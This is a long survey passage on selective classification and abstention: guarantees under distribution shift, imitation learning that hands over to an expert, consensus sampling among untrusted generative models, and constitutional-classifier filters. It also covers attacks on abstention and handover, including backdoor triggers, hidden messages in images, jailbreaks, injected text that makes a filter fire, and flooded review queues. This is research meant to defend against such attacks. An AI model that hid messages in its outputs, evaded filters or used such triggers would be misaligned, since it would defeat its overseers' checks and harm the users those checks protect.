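Most recent selective classifiers give each input a confidence score and accept it if the score exceeds a threshold, without using the rest of the test batch. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the best possible score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests. Let p_c be the density of the inputs that the classifier gets right and p_w the density of those it gets wrong. The best score is p_c(x)/p_w(x). Among all rules that accept a given share of the correctly classified inputs, a threshold on this score accepts the fewest misclassified ones.

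Neither density is known, so Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from distances between the network's internal features. An input scores highly if it is close to training examples that the network classified correctly and far from those it misclassified. They combine this score with the gap between the network's two highest outputs. The lemma applies to the inputs the classifier receives in use, but the ratio is estimated from training examples, so the score is not guaranteed to stay optimal if the input distribution shifts.

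They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and on six variants that include sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted images. Their main measure is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over every possible acceptance rate. For the image model CLIP, this average was 8.4% with the usual score (the highest class probability), 5.7% with the gap alone and 5.0% with the combined score. On Amazon product reviews, the best combination reduced it only from 13.9% to 13.6%. The shifted test sets also contained ordinary inputs, and none contained inputs chosen by an adversary.

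Confidence becomes less informative as the inputs change, even without an adversary. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare selective classifiers with a perfect ranking, which accepts every correctly classified input before any misclassified one. With such a ranking, a classifier with 80% accuracy could answer 80% of inputs without error, or 90% of inputs with 89% accuracy. The gap from this ideal grew with the severity of corruption in photographs, and on tissue slides from a new hospital. Adjusting the confidence scores to match actual success rates helps little, because it hardly changes their order. Averaging several independently trained networks helps more.

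Other work sets the threshold with a statistical guarantee. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options. They set thresholds that limit the error rate among accepted inputs to 10%, as long as the inputs resemble the calibration data. When the inputs shifted away from that data, the error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with a learned uncertainty score, and in 5 to 15 with the highest option probability as the score. They state that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system has not seen.

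A certificate can cover a shift if the ratio Q/P is known. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) certifies both a maximum error rate among accepted inputs and a minimum share of inputs answered. In 1,024 simulated settings, its method issued 583 certificates when given the exact ratio and eight when it had to estimate the ratio, and none were false. A simpler plug-in method without this guarantee had statistically significant violations in 662 settings. Liu and colleagues also prove that if only an upper limit on the ratio is known, no method can always succeed, however much data it has. An adversary may exceed even that limit. *KMM-CP* (2026) handles unbounded ratios by predicting only in regions that the training data cover and abstaining elsewhere.

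### How to judge a claimed result

Two systems with the same published error rate can differ greatly, because some papers divide the number of errors by all inputs and others by accepted inputs only. The first rate equals the second multiplied by the share of inputs accepted. The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues bound the first rate, while the curves from their letter experiment show the second. A system that answers almost nothing can also have a low error rate among accepted inputs. A useful report therefore gives the error rate among accepted test inputs, the share of test inputs accepted and the rejection rate on P.

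Results at a single threshold may be the best of many, so it is better to show the whole curve of error against the share of inputs accepted. A more accurate classifier has a smaller area under this curve even if it is no better at choosing when to abstain. Heng and Soh therefore also report a normalized area, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. CLIP's average normalized area falls from 0.387 with the usual score to 0.163 with their best combination. Ordinary and shifted inputs should have separate curves, because good results on ordinary inputs can hide bad results on shifted ones.

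Security claims need to be tested with attacks designed against both the rejector and the classifier, as the broken detectors for small alterations show. For the procedure above, the attacker should know how the engineer trains the second model and be able to rerun the whole procedure on each candidate batch. One attack to try is the batch of many different mistakes. Another mixes a small group of harmful inputs with many obviously foreign ones. The second model may learn to recognize only the obviously foreign inputs, leaving the harmful group below the threshold. Rejectron would remove the obviously foreign inputs and search again, but a single-round procedure stops after the first search.

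The batch size determines whether any theorem applies. Even for thresholds on a line, with 50 training inputs, 50 test inputs and δ = 1%, Rejectron's transductive formula gives an ε* of 65%. Results on batches of 10 to 50 inputs, such as Detectron's, are therefore supported only by experiments.

Small samples also limit what an evaluator can verify with labels. To certify an error rate below 5% among accepted inputs with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs at least 59 accepted inputs with no errors. Choosing the best of many thresholds raises this minimum. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compares 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size on CIFAR-10 photographs, which raises it to 171. With 250 labelled images, a score based on feature distance could not be certified at 5%. With 1,000 images, a score based on the spread of the predicted probabilities could be certified, and it accepted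 84.8% of the test images with an observed error rate of 2.05%. Gogulapati warns against confusing the 5% target, the certified upper bound and the observed rate, which is usually much lower than the other two. The experiment used one trained network and no shifted images, so it did not measure performance under shift.

If the true labels have changed, none of these checks works without new labels. A change in how often each label occurs is easier to find. Saeed and colleagues compared the labels their models predicted in windows of 50 inputs with the usual frequencies, and detected 95% to 99% of such shifts, which other detectors missed. If the labelling rule itself has changed, the operator has to label a random sample of accepted inputs under the current rule. If the classifier gets about 300 of these right in a row, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted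 inputs is below 1% at that time.

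## Abstention when the output is a text or an action

In all the guarantees so far, an accepted answer is an error if it differs from the one correct label. But a driver can often steer in several acceptable ways, and a request for a poem has many good answers. A guarantee for such tasks needs another standard for errors, such as an expert's behaviour or a set of harmful outputs.

### Copying an expert and knowing when to stop

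An agent can learn to drive by copying recorded demonstrations. Its policy, the rule that chooses an action in each state, may fail on icy roads because the same turn of the wheel has a different effect there and leads to states the demonstrations never covered. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel and colleagues extend PQ-learning to this problem.

Their model has a training environment and a test environment with the same states, actions and costs but different dynamics. The learner receives demonstrations from the training environment that show the expert's states and actions. It also receives recordings of the same expert in the test environment, but these show only the states. For example, dashcam footage from a new city shows the road but not the steering commands.

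The learner returns a policy and a stopping rule, which must meet two conditions:

- In the training environment, the agent stops with probability at most ε.
- In the test environment, the agent's expected cost before it stops exceeds the expert's by at most ε, with the same stopping rule applied to both.

These limits correspond to rej_P and err_Q. The learner could run Rejectron separately for each step of a trajectory, but the per-step errors add up. The number of trajectories needed grows with the square of the number of steps, a factor of 10,000 for 100 steps.

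Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids this factor by judging whole trajectories. It picks a base policy that fits all the demonstrations and a set of validators, which are other policies that also fit them. The agent follows the base policy and stops at the first state where any validator would act differently. As long as the agent has acted exactly as the expert would, it is in a state the expert could also have reached, so the demonstrations are a fair guide to what comes next. The agent therefore only has to stop before it first departs from what the expert would do.

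The learner doesn't know which policy is the expert's, so the validators have to work whichever one it is. Suppose we draw 99 validators and one challenger at random from the same distribution over policies. On any recorded trajectory, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the base policy, so the challenger disagrees before all the validators with probability at most 1%. The minimax theorem then implies that there is one way of drawing 99 validators that keeps this probability at most 1%, averaged over the recordings, for every possible challenger, including the expert's policy.

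For deterministic policies, both rates shrink as √(log|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of trajectories of each kind. With a million candidates, a million trajectories of each kind and δ = 5%, one setting of the algorithm uses 280 validators. The theorem then limits stops in the training environment to 0.8% and the extra cost to 8.1% of the highest possible trajectory cost. The number of steps affects these bounds only if it raises that highest cost or the number of candidate policies.

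Experts who act partly at random are harder to copy, because two policies can differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. For these experts, SeqRejectron adds up the differences between the policies' action probabilities along the trajectory and stops when the sum exceeds a threshold θ. Even for a single decision, the number of demonstrations must grow as 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε², so reducing ε tenfold requires 1,000 times as many.

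Limiting costs before the stop would be of little use if the agent handed over a car that was already skidding. Goel and colleagues therefore also bound the cost of the whole trip when the expert takes over at the stopping point. When the expert's costs vary little, this bound shrinks faster than the bound on costs before the stop.

If no candidate policy matches the expert exactly, both rates are of order √Δ even with unlimited data. Δ is the probability that the best candidate departs from the expert at least once in a trajectory, measured in the environment where this is more likely. If the best candidate has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of departing at each step, it departs in 9.5% of 100-step trajectories, so √Δ is about 31%.

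Goel and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated moon lander. They trained the agent without wind, then added wind and a stronger initial push. Each of 20 trials used 30 demonstrations and 30 test recordings. With θ = 2, the agent almost never handed over in the training environment but often did in the wind, and the handovers kept costs below those of the agent alone. The researchers chose the three validators with a heuristic because no efficient exact method is known for random policies. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the result.

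### Returning only what several models could have written

PQ-learning assumes that the training labels are correct but allows arbitrary test inputs. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) considers the case where the prompt may be harmless but some of the models answering it are untrustworthy. A malicious model could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture, or a security hole in a long program, and inspecting the output may not reveal it.

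Their system combines k models, of which it assumes that s are safe, without knowing which. It works as follows.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it generate an output y.
2. Compute the probability that each model gives to y.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and return y with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If y was not returned, go back to step 1. After R failed rounds, abstain.

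Here is an example with k = 3 and s = 2. Outputs A and B are safe, X is unsafe, and model 3 is malicious.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance once generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 39% | 59% | 0% | 19.5% | 60% |
| X | 1% | 1% | 100% | 1% | 3% |

A model picked at random would produce X 34% of the time. With R = 5, the system returns X 2.3% of the time and abstains 7.5% of the time.

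The fifth column gives the probability that a single round returns each output. This probability is the average of the s smallest values, so it can't exceed the average over the s safe models, whichever they are. Over R rounds, the probability of an unsafe output is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, or 5% in the example. This bound holds for any set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define the set.

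The probability of abstaining after R rounds is exactly (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the sum of the fifth column, here 40.5%. Kalai and colleagues show that Z is at least Δ/s if more than half the models are safe. Δ is the overlap of the safe models, which is the sum over all outputs of the smallest probability that any safe model gives each output. With an overlap of 0.2 and s = 2, the probability of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. Bringing that bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also multiplies the risk bound by 44. No other method can lower both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk factor for the same models.

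Kalai and colleagues tried this with an image generator and 30 prompts. Two sources were ordinary, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in each picture. The system returned none of the altered pictures. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the formula predicts abstention rates of about 50% with one round and 6% with four. The results are consistent with these predictions, given the small number of prompts.

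Separately trained models overlap far less on long texts. Suppose a text involves 1,000 independent choices of style, each between two options. One safe model picks each option half the time, while the other picks the first option 60% of the time. Their overlap is then at most 0.6%, and if a third model never writes anything they would write, four rounds end in abstention more than 98% of the time. Real models may overlap more, since a model that starts with one punctuation style tends to keep it. Overlap is also much easier to achieve for short answers, such as yes or no.

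The risk bound applies to each prompt separately, and only if s models are safe on that prompt. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger in one model gains little, because the other models still respond safely to it. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training, often works on many models at once, and the bound does not apply if fewer than s models remain safe.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains half as often. After R failed rounds, it tosses a coin and either abstains or returns one of the outputs that failed the acceptance test. Kalai and colleagues' bound doesn't cover these outputs. In the example with a single round, the variant raises the probability of X from 1% to 17.5%.

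### When a defender can answer an attack but not detect it

The equivalence between detection and mitigation holds for classifiers, but not in general for generative models. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which a defender can't detect an attack but can mitigate it by replacing the model's answers with valid ones.

Every input in this task has a level, and a valid answer to an input of level k is an input of level at least k + √k, rounded down. Producing an answer of level m requires m digital signatures, which are available only from training samples. A model trained on K samples can therefore answer inputs only up to a level of order K.

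The attacker starts with an easy input and repeatedly feeds the model's answers back to it as new inputs. If the model can answer inputs up to level 10,000, the attacker reaches one it can't answer in about 200 steps. The attacker then encrypts that input. Half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted too, so no efficient detector can tell the attacker's input from an ordinary one, even with far more samples than the model had.

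A defender who may replace the model's answer can still succeed by drawing about √K fresh samples after publishing the model. The attacker has seen far fewer than K samples and can't get beyond the levels in the model's answers, so the signatures in the fresh samples are enough to answer any input the attacker can produce. The defender computes the answer without decrypting the input.

The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist:

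- Strongly unforgeable signatures, which nobody can produce from earlier ones.
- Publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs, which are short proofs that someone holds a given number of signatures, without revealing them.
- Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted inputs and lets the attacker check that the model's encrypted answer is wrong.

A later version of the paper adds a task in which the scarce resource is computing time instead of data. The defender continues a long calculation from the point the attacker's input has reached. This version assumes that some calculations can't be sped up much by running parts of them in parallel.

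Both tasks are artificial, so the result doesn't show that attacks on chatbots are undetectable. But it rules out a general theorem like the one for classifiers. On these tasks, a system that can only accept or refuse fails, while one that spends more effort on its answer succeeds.

### Filters on deployed language models

Companies that offer language models often run separate classifiers on prompts and answers, and block exchanges that look dangerous. Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers, after the written rules that define what they should block. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with ordinary users, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, but the increase was not statistically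 significant.

In the next version, a low-compute probe monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a month-long trial on real traffic, from December 2025, in which the filter ran without affecting users. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of those passed on. This rate can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.38 points, because that figure was an increase and was based on conversations instead of queries.

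The refusal rate corresponds to rej_P, and a month of real traffic measures it well for that model and that period. Some of the refused queries were probably harmful, so the share of harmless queries refused may be below 0.05%. The counterpart of err_Q is the rate of harmful answers that get through, and no theorem bounds it. The evidence is that testers found no universal jailbreak, a single method that draws answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. This shows what those testers could do in the time they had, but an attacker with a new method may do better. As with any fixed accepted set, a prompt that gets past the filter once can be reused until someone updates the filter.

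Developers can reduce this risk by blocking more requests. Anthropic says its classifiers block some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution, and it made this safety margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, reports that under 5% of requests went to a weaker model at launch. That upper bound is 100 times the refusal rate in the December trial, though the filters covered different risks.

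An average over all traffic can also hide very high rates for some users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false alarms, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A biologist could therefore have had nearly every work question diverted while the overall rate stayed below 5%. These users still received an answer, but from a less capable model. Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5.

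## Forced abstention and the cost of passing decisions to people

An attacker who can't make a classifier err may still be able to make it abstain. The attacker can submit so many odd inputs that the people who review rejected inputs have no time for anyone else's. The attacker can also try to get other people's honest inputs rejected, so that a patient waits for a diagnosis or a seller's listing stays offline.

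PQ-learning doesn't protect against a flood of unusual inputs, because it sets no absolute limit on the rejection rate on Q. An attacker can fill the human review queue just by sending inputs unlike the training data, without knowing anything about the classifier.

Honest inputs are better protected, because in the transductive setting the learner rejects at most ε*·n of the inputs that the attacker leaves unaltered. In the intervals example, the learner rejects any gap that holds more than 100 of the 10,000 test inputs. An attacker can get one particular honest input rejected by placing 100 inputs in the same gap, but this uses 1% of the test set and typically blocks only one or two honest inputs. At most 99 gaps can exceed the limit at once, so the attacker cannot block most honest users.

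However, a limit on the total number of false rejections doesn't protect any particular user. A limit of 1% on a million inputs permits 10,000 false rejections, and all of them could involve patients of one small clinic.

The limit also doesn't apply when the attacker alters the victim's input, because Goldwasser and colleagues count a rejection as false only if the input was unmodified. An attacker could make small changes to honest inputs by putting a sticker on a road sign or by controlling a program that processes other people's files. An attacker who can alter 5% of honest inputs this way could get that entire 5% rejected without violating the theorem.

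### What a forced abstention costs in each framework

If an attacker controls 50,000 of a million inputs and the learner rejects all 50,000, the frameworks in this report count those rejections very differently.

| Framework | Loss counted for the 50,000 rejections |
|---|---|
| PQ-learning and Rejectron | None |
| Sequential model with injected inputs | None |
| TDS learning | None, even if the learner also rejects the other 950,000 inputs |
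| Fixed price, with α = 0.1 | As much as 5,000 errors |
| Small alterations, Tramèr's measure | None |
| Small alterations, Chen and colleagues' measure | As much as 50,000 errors, if the alterations are small enough |

Assigning no loss to rejected inputs is reasonable if they belong to the attacker, who has no claim to an answer, although this ignores the time people spend reviewing them. It is much harder to defend if the inputs belong to honest users and the attacker has only altered them.

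The fixed price comes closest to what an operator pays, because the bound in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* adds α for every input the attacker alters. This is accurate as long as later reviews cost no more than the first.

### A million inputs a day

If a service receives a million inputs a day and rejects 1% of ordinary ones, it sends 10,000 cases a day to reviewers. If an attacker then replaces 5% of the inputs and the classifier rejects all 50,000 replacements, reviewers receive up to 60,000 cases a day, including up to 10,000 honest inputs. At ten seconds per case, the work grows from 28 hours a day to up to 167. If each reviewer can work six hours a day, the service needs up to 28 reviewers instead of five.

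Reviewers also make mistakes. If they err on a fraction h of the cases they see, the error rate of the whole system is

err_Q + h·(share of inputs rejected).

Suppose the classifier accepts and mislabels 2,000 inputs a day, with or without the attack. Suppose also that, without abstention, it mislabels half of the 10,000 ordinary inputs it would have rejected and all of the attacker's inputs. The table compares three values of h with a system that never abstains.

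| Who decides the doubtful inputs | Errors on an ordinary day | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 7,000 | 57,000 |
| Reviewers who err on 2% | 2,200 | 3,200 |
| Reviewers who err on 10% | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Reviewers who err on 40% | 6,000 | 26,000 |

Abstention reduces errors in every case, but only slightly on ordinary days with the weakest reviewers. If reviewers erred on more than half of the doubtful inputs, the service would make fewer errors on ordinary days by letting the classifier guess.

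The table assumes that reviewers get through every case. Suppose instead that they can handle 20,000 a day, twice the ordinary load, and err on 10%. During the attack, 40,000 cases a day are left over, and the outcome depends on what the service does with them:

- If they wait, the backlog reaches 200,000 after five days. An input rejected then waits ten days for its turn. Once the attack ends, the backlog shrinks by only 10,000 a day, so it takes another 20 days to clear.
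- If the service falls back on the classifier's answers and reviewers pick their cases at random, there are about 41,000 errors a day. Most of the protection is gone.
- If the service blocks whatever nobody has reviewed, errors stay at 4,000 a day, but about 6,700 honest users a day get no answer.

To keep up, reviewers must be able to handle a share of all inputs equal to the ordinary rejection rate plus the attacker's share. Reviewers who can handle 20,000 inputs a day can therefore keep up with an attacker who sends 1% of the traffic. An operator can add reviewers or make it harder for one person to submit many inputs. If the attacker's inputs are near-copies of each other, reviewers can also judge them as a group, but a more careful attacker would vary them.

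Some systems abstain less when the queue is long, which is sensible if the load varies by chance but creates another weakness under attack. In the earlier example of a language model that passes questions to experts, the model answers everything itself once about 500 questions are waiting, however unsure it is. An attacker could fill the queue and then submit the inputs that the system would normally have passed on.

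### Attacks on the handover

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied attacks whose only aim is to make a system abstain. Their system answers if a program called a certifier can prove that no small alteration of the input would change the classifier's answer. Otherwise a fallback takes over, which may be a person. They express the average cost per input as

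c_model + a·c_fallback,

where a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains. A model answers in milliseconds, while a person needs at least seconds, about 1,000 times as long. With costs of 1 and 1,000, raising a from 1% to 6% raises the average cost from 11 to 61.

Lorenz and colleagues interfered with the classifier's training so that a particular mark on an input would make the certifier's proof fail. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the proof succeeded for 97.1% of ordinary images but only 14.6% of marked ones. An operator who tested the system on ordinary images would not notice the attack. The attacker in this experiment controlled the training, but Lorenz and colleagues also succeeded by adding mislabelled examples amounting to 1% of the training data. Existing defences against hidden triggers did little or nothing to stop the attacks. Rejectron's guarantees don't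 cover such an attack, because they require correct training labels.

Lorenz and colleagues describe two possible consequences. A car that can't certify its reading of marked road signs would keep handing control back to the driver. An app store that sends uncertified programs to human reviewers could run out of reviewers, which would delay everyone's updates.

The filters on language models could have a similar weakness. If an attacker can add text to a document that someone else's assistant will read, and that text sets off the filter, the assistant may refuse an honest request. Refusal rates on ordinary traffic don't measure how easily an attacker could cause such refusals.

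Other attacks change who receives a case. In learning to defer, a trained rule called a rejector assigns each input either to the model or to one of several experts. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) showed that small changes to the input can make the rejector assign cases wrongly. An untargeted attack sends cases to experts who are bad at them, while a targeted attack sends them to an expert the attacker has chosen, who may be the weakest or an accomplice paid per case.

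They tested both on photographs in 100 categories, with simulated experts. The table shows the share of photographs that the whole system labelled correctly, first with an earlier method and then with their defence, SARD.

| Situation | Earlier method | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted attack | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack that sends cases to the weakest expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

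SARD trains the rejector to keep its scores steady when an input changes slightly. This lowered accuracy on these photographs by 5.8 percentage points when there was no attack, but it barely reduced performance on two other tasks, predicting house prices and detecting objects.

SARD also has a theoretical guarantee called consistency. Under certain assumptions about the possible rejectors, if training comes close to minimizing SARD's training loss, the rejector also comes close to the lowest possible loss under small alterations to inputs. The guarantee doesn't limit how many cases an attacker can send to people. The loss penalizes each assignment separately, with no added penalty for an expert's 1,000th case of the day. The guarantee also doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs sent in bulk, because it assumes the attacker can only make small changes to honest inputs.

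### Operators who abstain dishonestly

A classifier's operator can also force abstentions. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender who wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender has its model label them "uncertain", which sends them to a slow review that many will abandon. Regulators who count refusals would not detect this practice.

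Rabanser and colleagues showed that such a model is easy to train. For the chosen group, they trained the model to spread its probability almost evenly over the possible labels, with slightly more on the correct one. In one experiment, the model predicted whether borrowers would repay. The chosen group was applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the data. The training pushed the model's confidence for this group towards 60%, so any rule that abstains at that level of confidence would abstain on nearly all of them. Its accuracy on the group was 93.7%, compared with 93.6% before, so an audit of accuracy would find no problem.

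An audit can reveal the manipulation by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 60% of the time when it is 60% confident, but the manipulated model is right much more often. Confidence and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points in the affected range of the loan experiment, and by 58 in an experiment with photographs.

The auditor must also know that the reported confidence comes from the model in use. Confidential Guardian ensures this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove the calculation is correct without revealing the model. The proof takes 0.42 seconds per loan record, or about seven minutes for 1,000 records. For a larger network that estimates age from face photographs, it would take about 333 seconds per photograph, or nearly four days for 1,000.

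Rabanser and colleagues note that the auditor's data must include enough people from the affected group, or the audit will miss the manipulation. Poor calibration also doesn't prove bad intent, since models that no one has manipulated can be badly calibrated.

The audit would not work for Rejectron, which has no confidence score. A dishonest operator could add invented inputs to the test batch that resemble the unwanted applicants, and the algorithm might then reject both. An auditor would have to check where the batch came from.

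### How well people decide the rejected cases

Two experiments found error rates of about 40%, as in the worked example, on the cases a model would pass to people.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. They used 80 photographs on which a model had abstained, chosen so that the model's own guess was right for half of them. With no information about the model, people were right 58.4% of the time, whereas earlier volunteers had been right on about 96% of all photographs. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is so large that accuracy on ordinary cases is clearly a poor guide to accuracy on rejected ones.

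People also tended to fail where the model failed. They were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model would have labelled correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it would have got wrong, which is no better than chance. A human reviewer is therefore a much less useful second check than one whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

These photographs were naturally difficult because the animals were distant or well hidden. An attacker's inputs may be much easier for people. For example, an explicit image behind a coloured rectangle can fool a detector, but a person recognizes it at once. The 2% row of the worked example may be realistic for such attacks, while the 40% row is closer to a queue filled with ordinary hard cases.

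Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they are told about the model. When Bondi and colleagues told people that the model had abstained, their accuracy rose from 58.4% to 61.9%, perhaps because the reviewers looked more carefully. Showing them the model's guess made them less accurate on average. On photographs where the guess was wrong, accuracy fell to 41.9% when reviewers saw the guess but weren't told that the model had abstained.

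The announcement had a less welcome effect in medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure described in written cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none. The model gave a separate prediction for each condition. For some clinicians, it withheld predictions that were likely to mislead and displayed a message that it deferred to them. The table shows the results for the conditions where the model's prediction was misleading or withheld.

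| | No AI | Misleading prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones. Out of 1,000 needed treatments, they missed about 310 without AI and 420 when the model abstained, which is no better than when its predictions misled them. The overall difference in accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was.

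Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it. They may also have focused on the conditions for which they could see a prediction. In the Serengeti experiment, by contrast, people answered only one question about each photograph, so no other predictions could distract them. Experience with such tools may help clinicians avoid these mistakes. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one and by two among those who had, although the study was too small to test this difference properly.

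The study may make abstention look better than it is, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real system would withhold more correct predictions and show more incorrect ones. On the other hand, the clinicians were answering an online survey and might take more care with real patients.

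Even so, passing only the difficult cases to people can save a great deal of work. Bondi and colleagues' model abstained on 1% of photographs, or about 1,000 a month. They estimate that reviewing these takes at most three hours, compared with 302 hours for all 109,000. But the 302 hours assumes ten seconds for every photograph, and they estimate that an easy one takes one second. Allowing one second for each easy photograph, a full review would take about 33 hours, so the saving is roughly tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Neither experiment tested how accuracy changes when a queue is growing and reviewers have to hurry.

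### Who gets rejected

Abstention can also make a classifier less fair. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. On all five of their data sets, average accuracy on the accepted inputs rose as the classifiers abstained more, but the groups with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others or became less accurate. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the inputs raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst.

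Abstaining when unsure can lower a classifier's accuracy on a group if it makes many confident mistakes there. Suppose it labels 50 of the group's 100 members correctly, and is confident in 20 of the correct labels and 30 of the wrong ones. If it abstains on the rest, it answers for 50 people and is right about 20 of them, so its accuracy falls from 50% to 40%.

Such mistakes often come from a misleading clue in the training data. In one data set, the task is to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed and untreated. The model can classify them as healthy with high confidence, so abstaining on uncertain cases may not send them to a doctor.

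Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when the classifier was about equally accurate on all groups before abstaining. They made accuracy roughly equal with a training method that focuses on the worst-performing group, but this method requires knowing each training example's group.

PQ-learning has a different fairness problem, because rej_P is an average. If a group makes up a share w of the training distribution P, its rejection rate can be as high as rej_P/w. With rej_P at 1%, a group that makes up 1% of P could be rejected entirely. If the operator collects more data so that the group makes up 20% of P, and rej_P stays the same, the limit falls to 5%. The operator can also measure each group's rejection rate on held-out examples.

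Goldwasser and colleagues warn against PQ-learning when the training data leave people out. They also note that designers could use abstention instead of collecting representative data, that a classifier may withhold answers that would have been correct, and that flagging people as unusual can expose those who would prefer to stay anonymous. Kalai and Kanade likewise write that abstention should not become an excuse for not collecting representative data.

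### Whether abstention makes a system safer

The best argument for abstention is that it turns errors into delays. The attacker's inputs go into a queue, where the operator can see them, count them and respond. In the worked example, abstention reduces the errors under attack from 57,000 to 8,000 when reviewers err on 10% of cases. The fallback is often what people did before the classifier existed. Jabbour and colleagues cite a 2026 article in which Azad, Krumholz and Saria call deferral to people a "first-class safety mechanism" in medicine.

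Jabbour and colleagues conclude that abstention shouldn't be a default safety mechanism. Their results support one of the strongest objections, that the guarantee covers only the classifier's errors, while the harm depends on what people do next. In their study, clinicians missed as many treatments when the model abstained as when it misled them. People may also fail on the same inputs as the model, and their time is limited, so an attacker who can't fool the classifier can try to force enough abstentions to overwhelm the reviewers. In most of the theorems, that attack carries no penalty.

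None of this contradicts the error bounds, but it means that a low err_Q is not enough to call a system safe. Abstention is a good safety measure where the following conditions hold:

- **A safe default exists.** Something acceptable happens to an input while nobody has decided it. A platform can keep a doubtful image offline, for example.
- **There is spare capacity.** Reviewers can handle the ordinary rejections plus the largest flood that the operator expects, or the operator can limit how much any one person submits.
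- **The delay is tolerable.** This has to be true of the delay during an attack and while the backlog clears, not only on an ordinary day.
- **Reviewers do better than the classifier on the rejected inputs.** The operator has to test this on those inputs, with reviewers who know that the system has abstained.

A platform that screens images before publication can often meet all four conditions. A hospital that uses a classifier to sort routine scans may meet them too, if radiologists have time to read the rejected scans as they did before. For emergency scans, even an hour's wait may be too long, so the hospital would need enough radiologists on hand for the day with the most rejected scans. A self-driving car on a motorway is the least able to meet the conditions, because stopping may be dangerous and the only reviewer is the driver, who may have a few seconds to take over.
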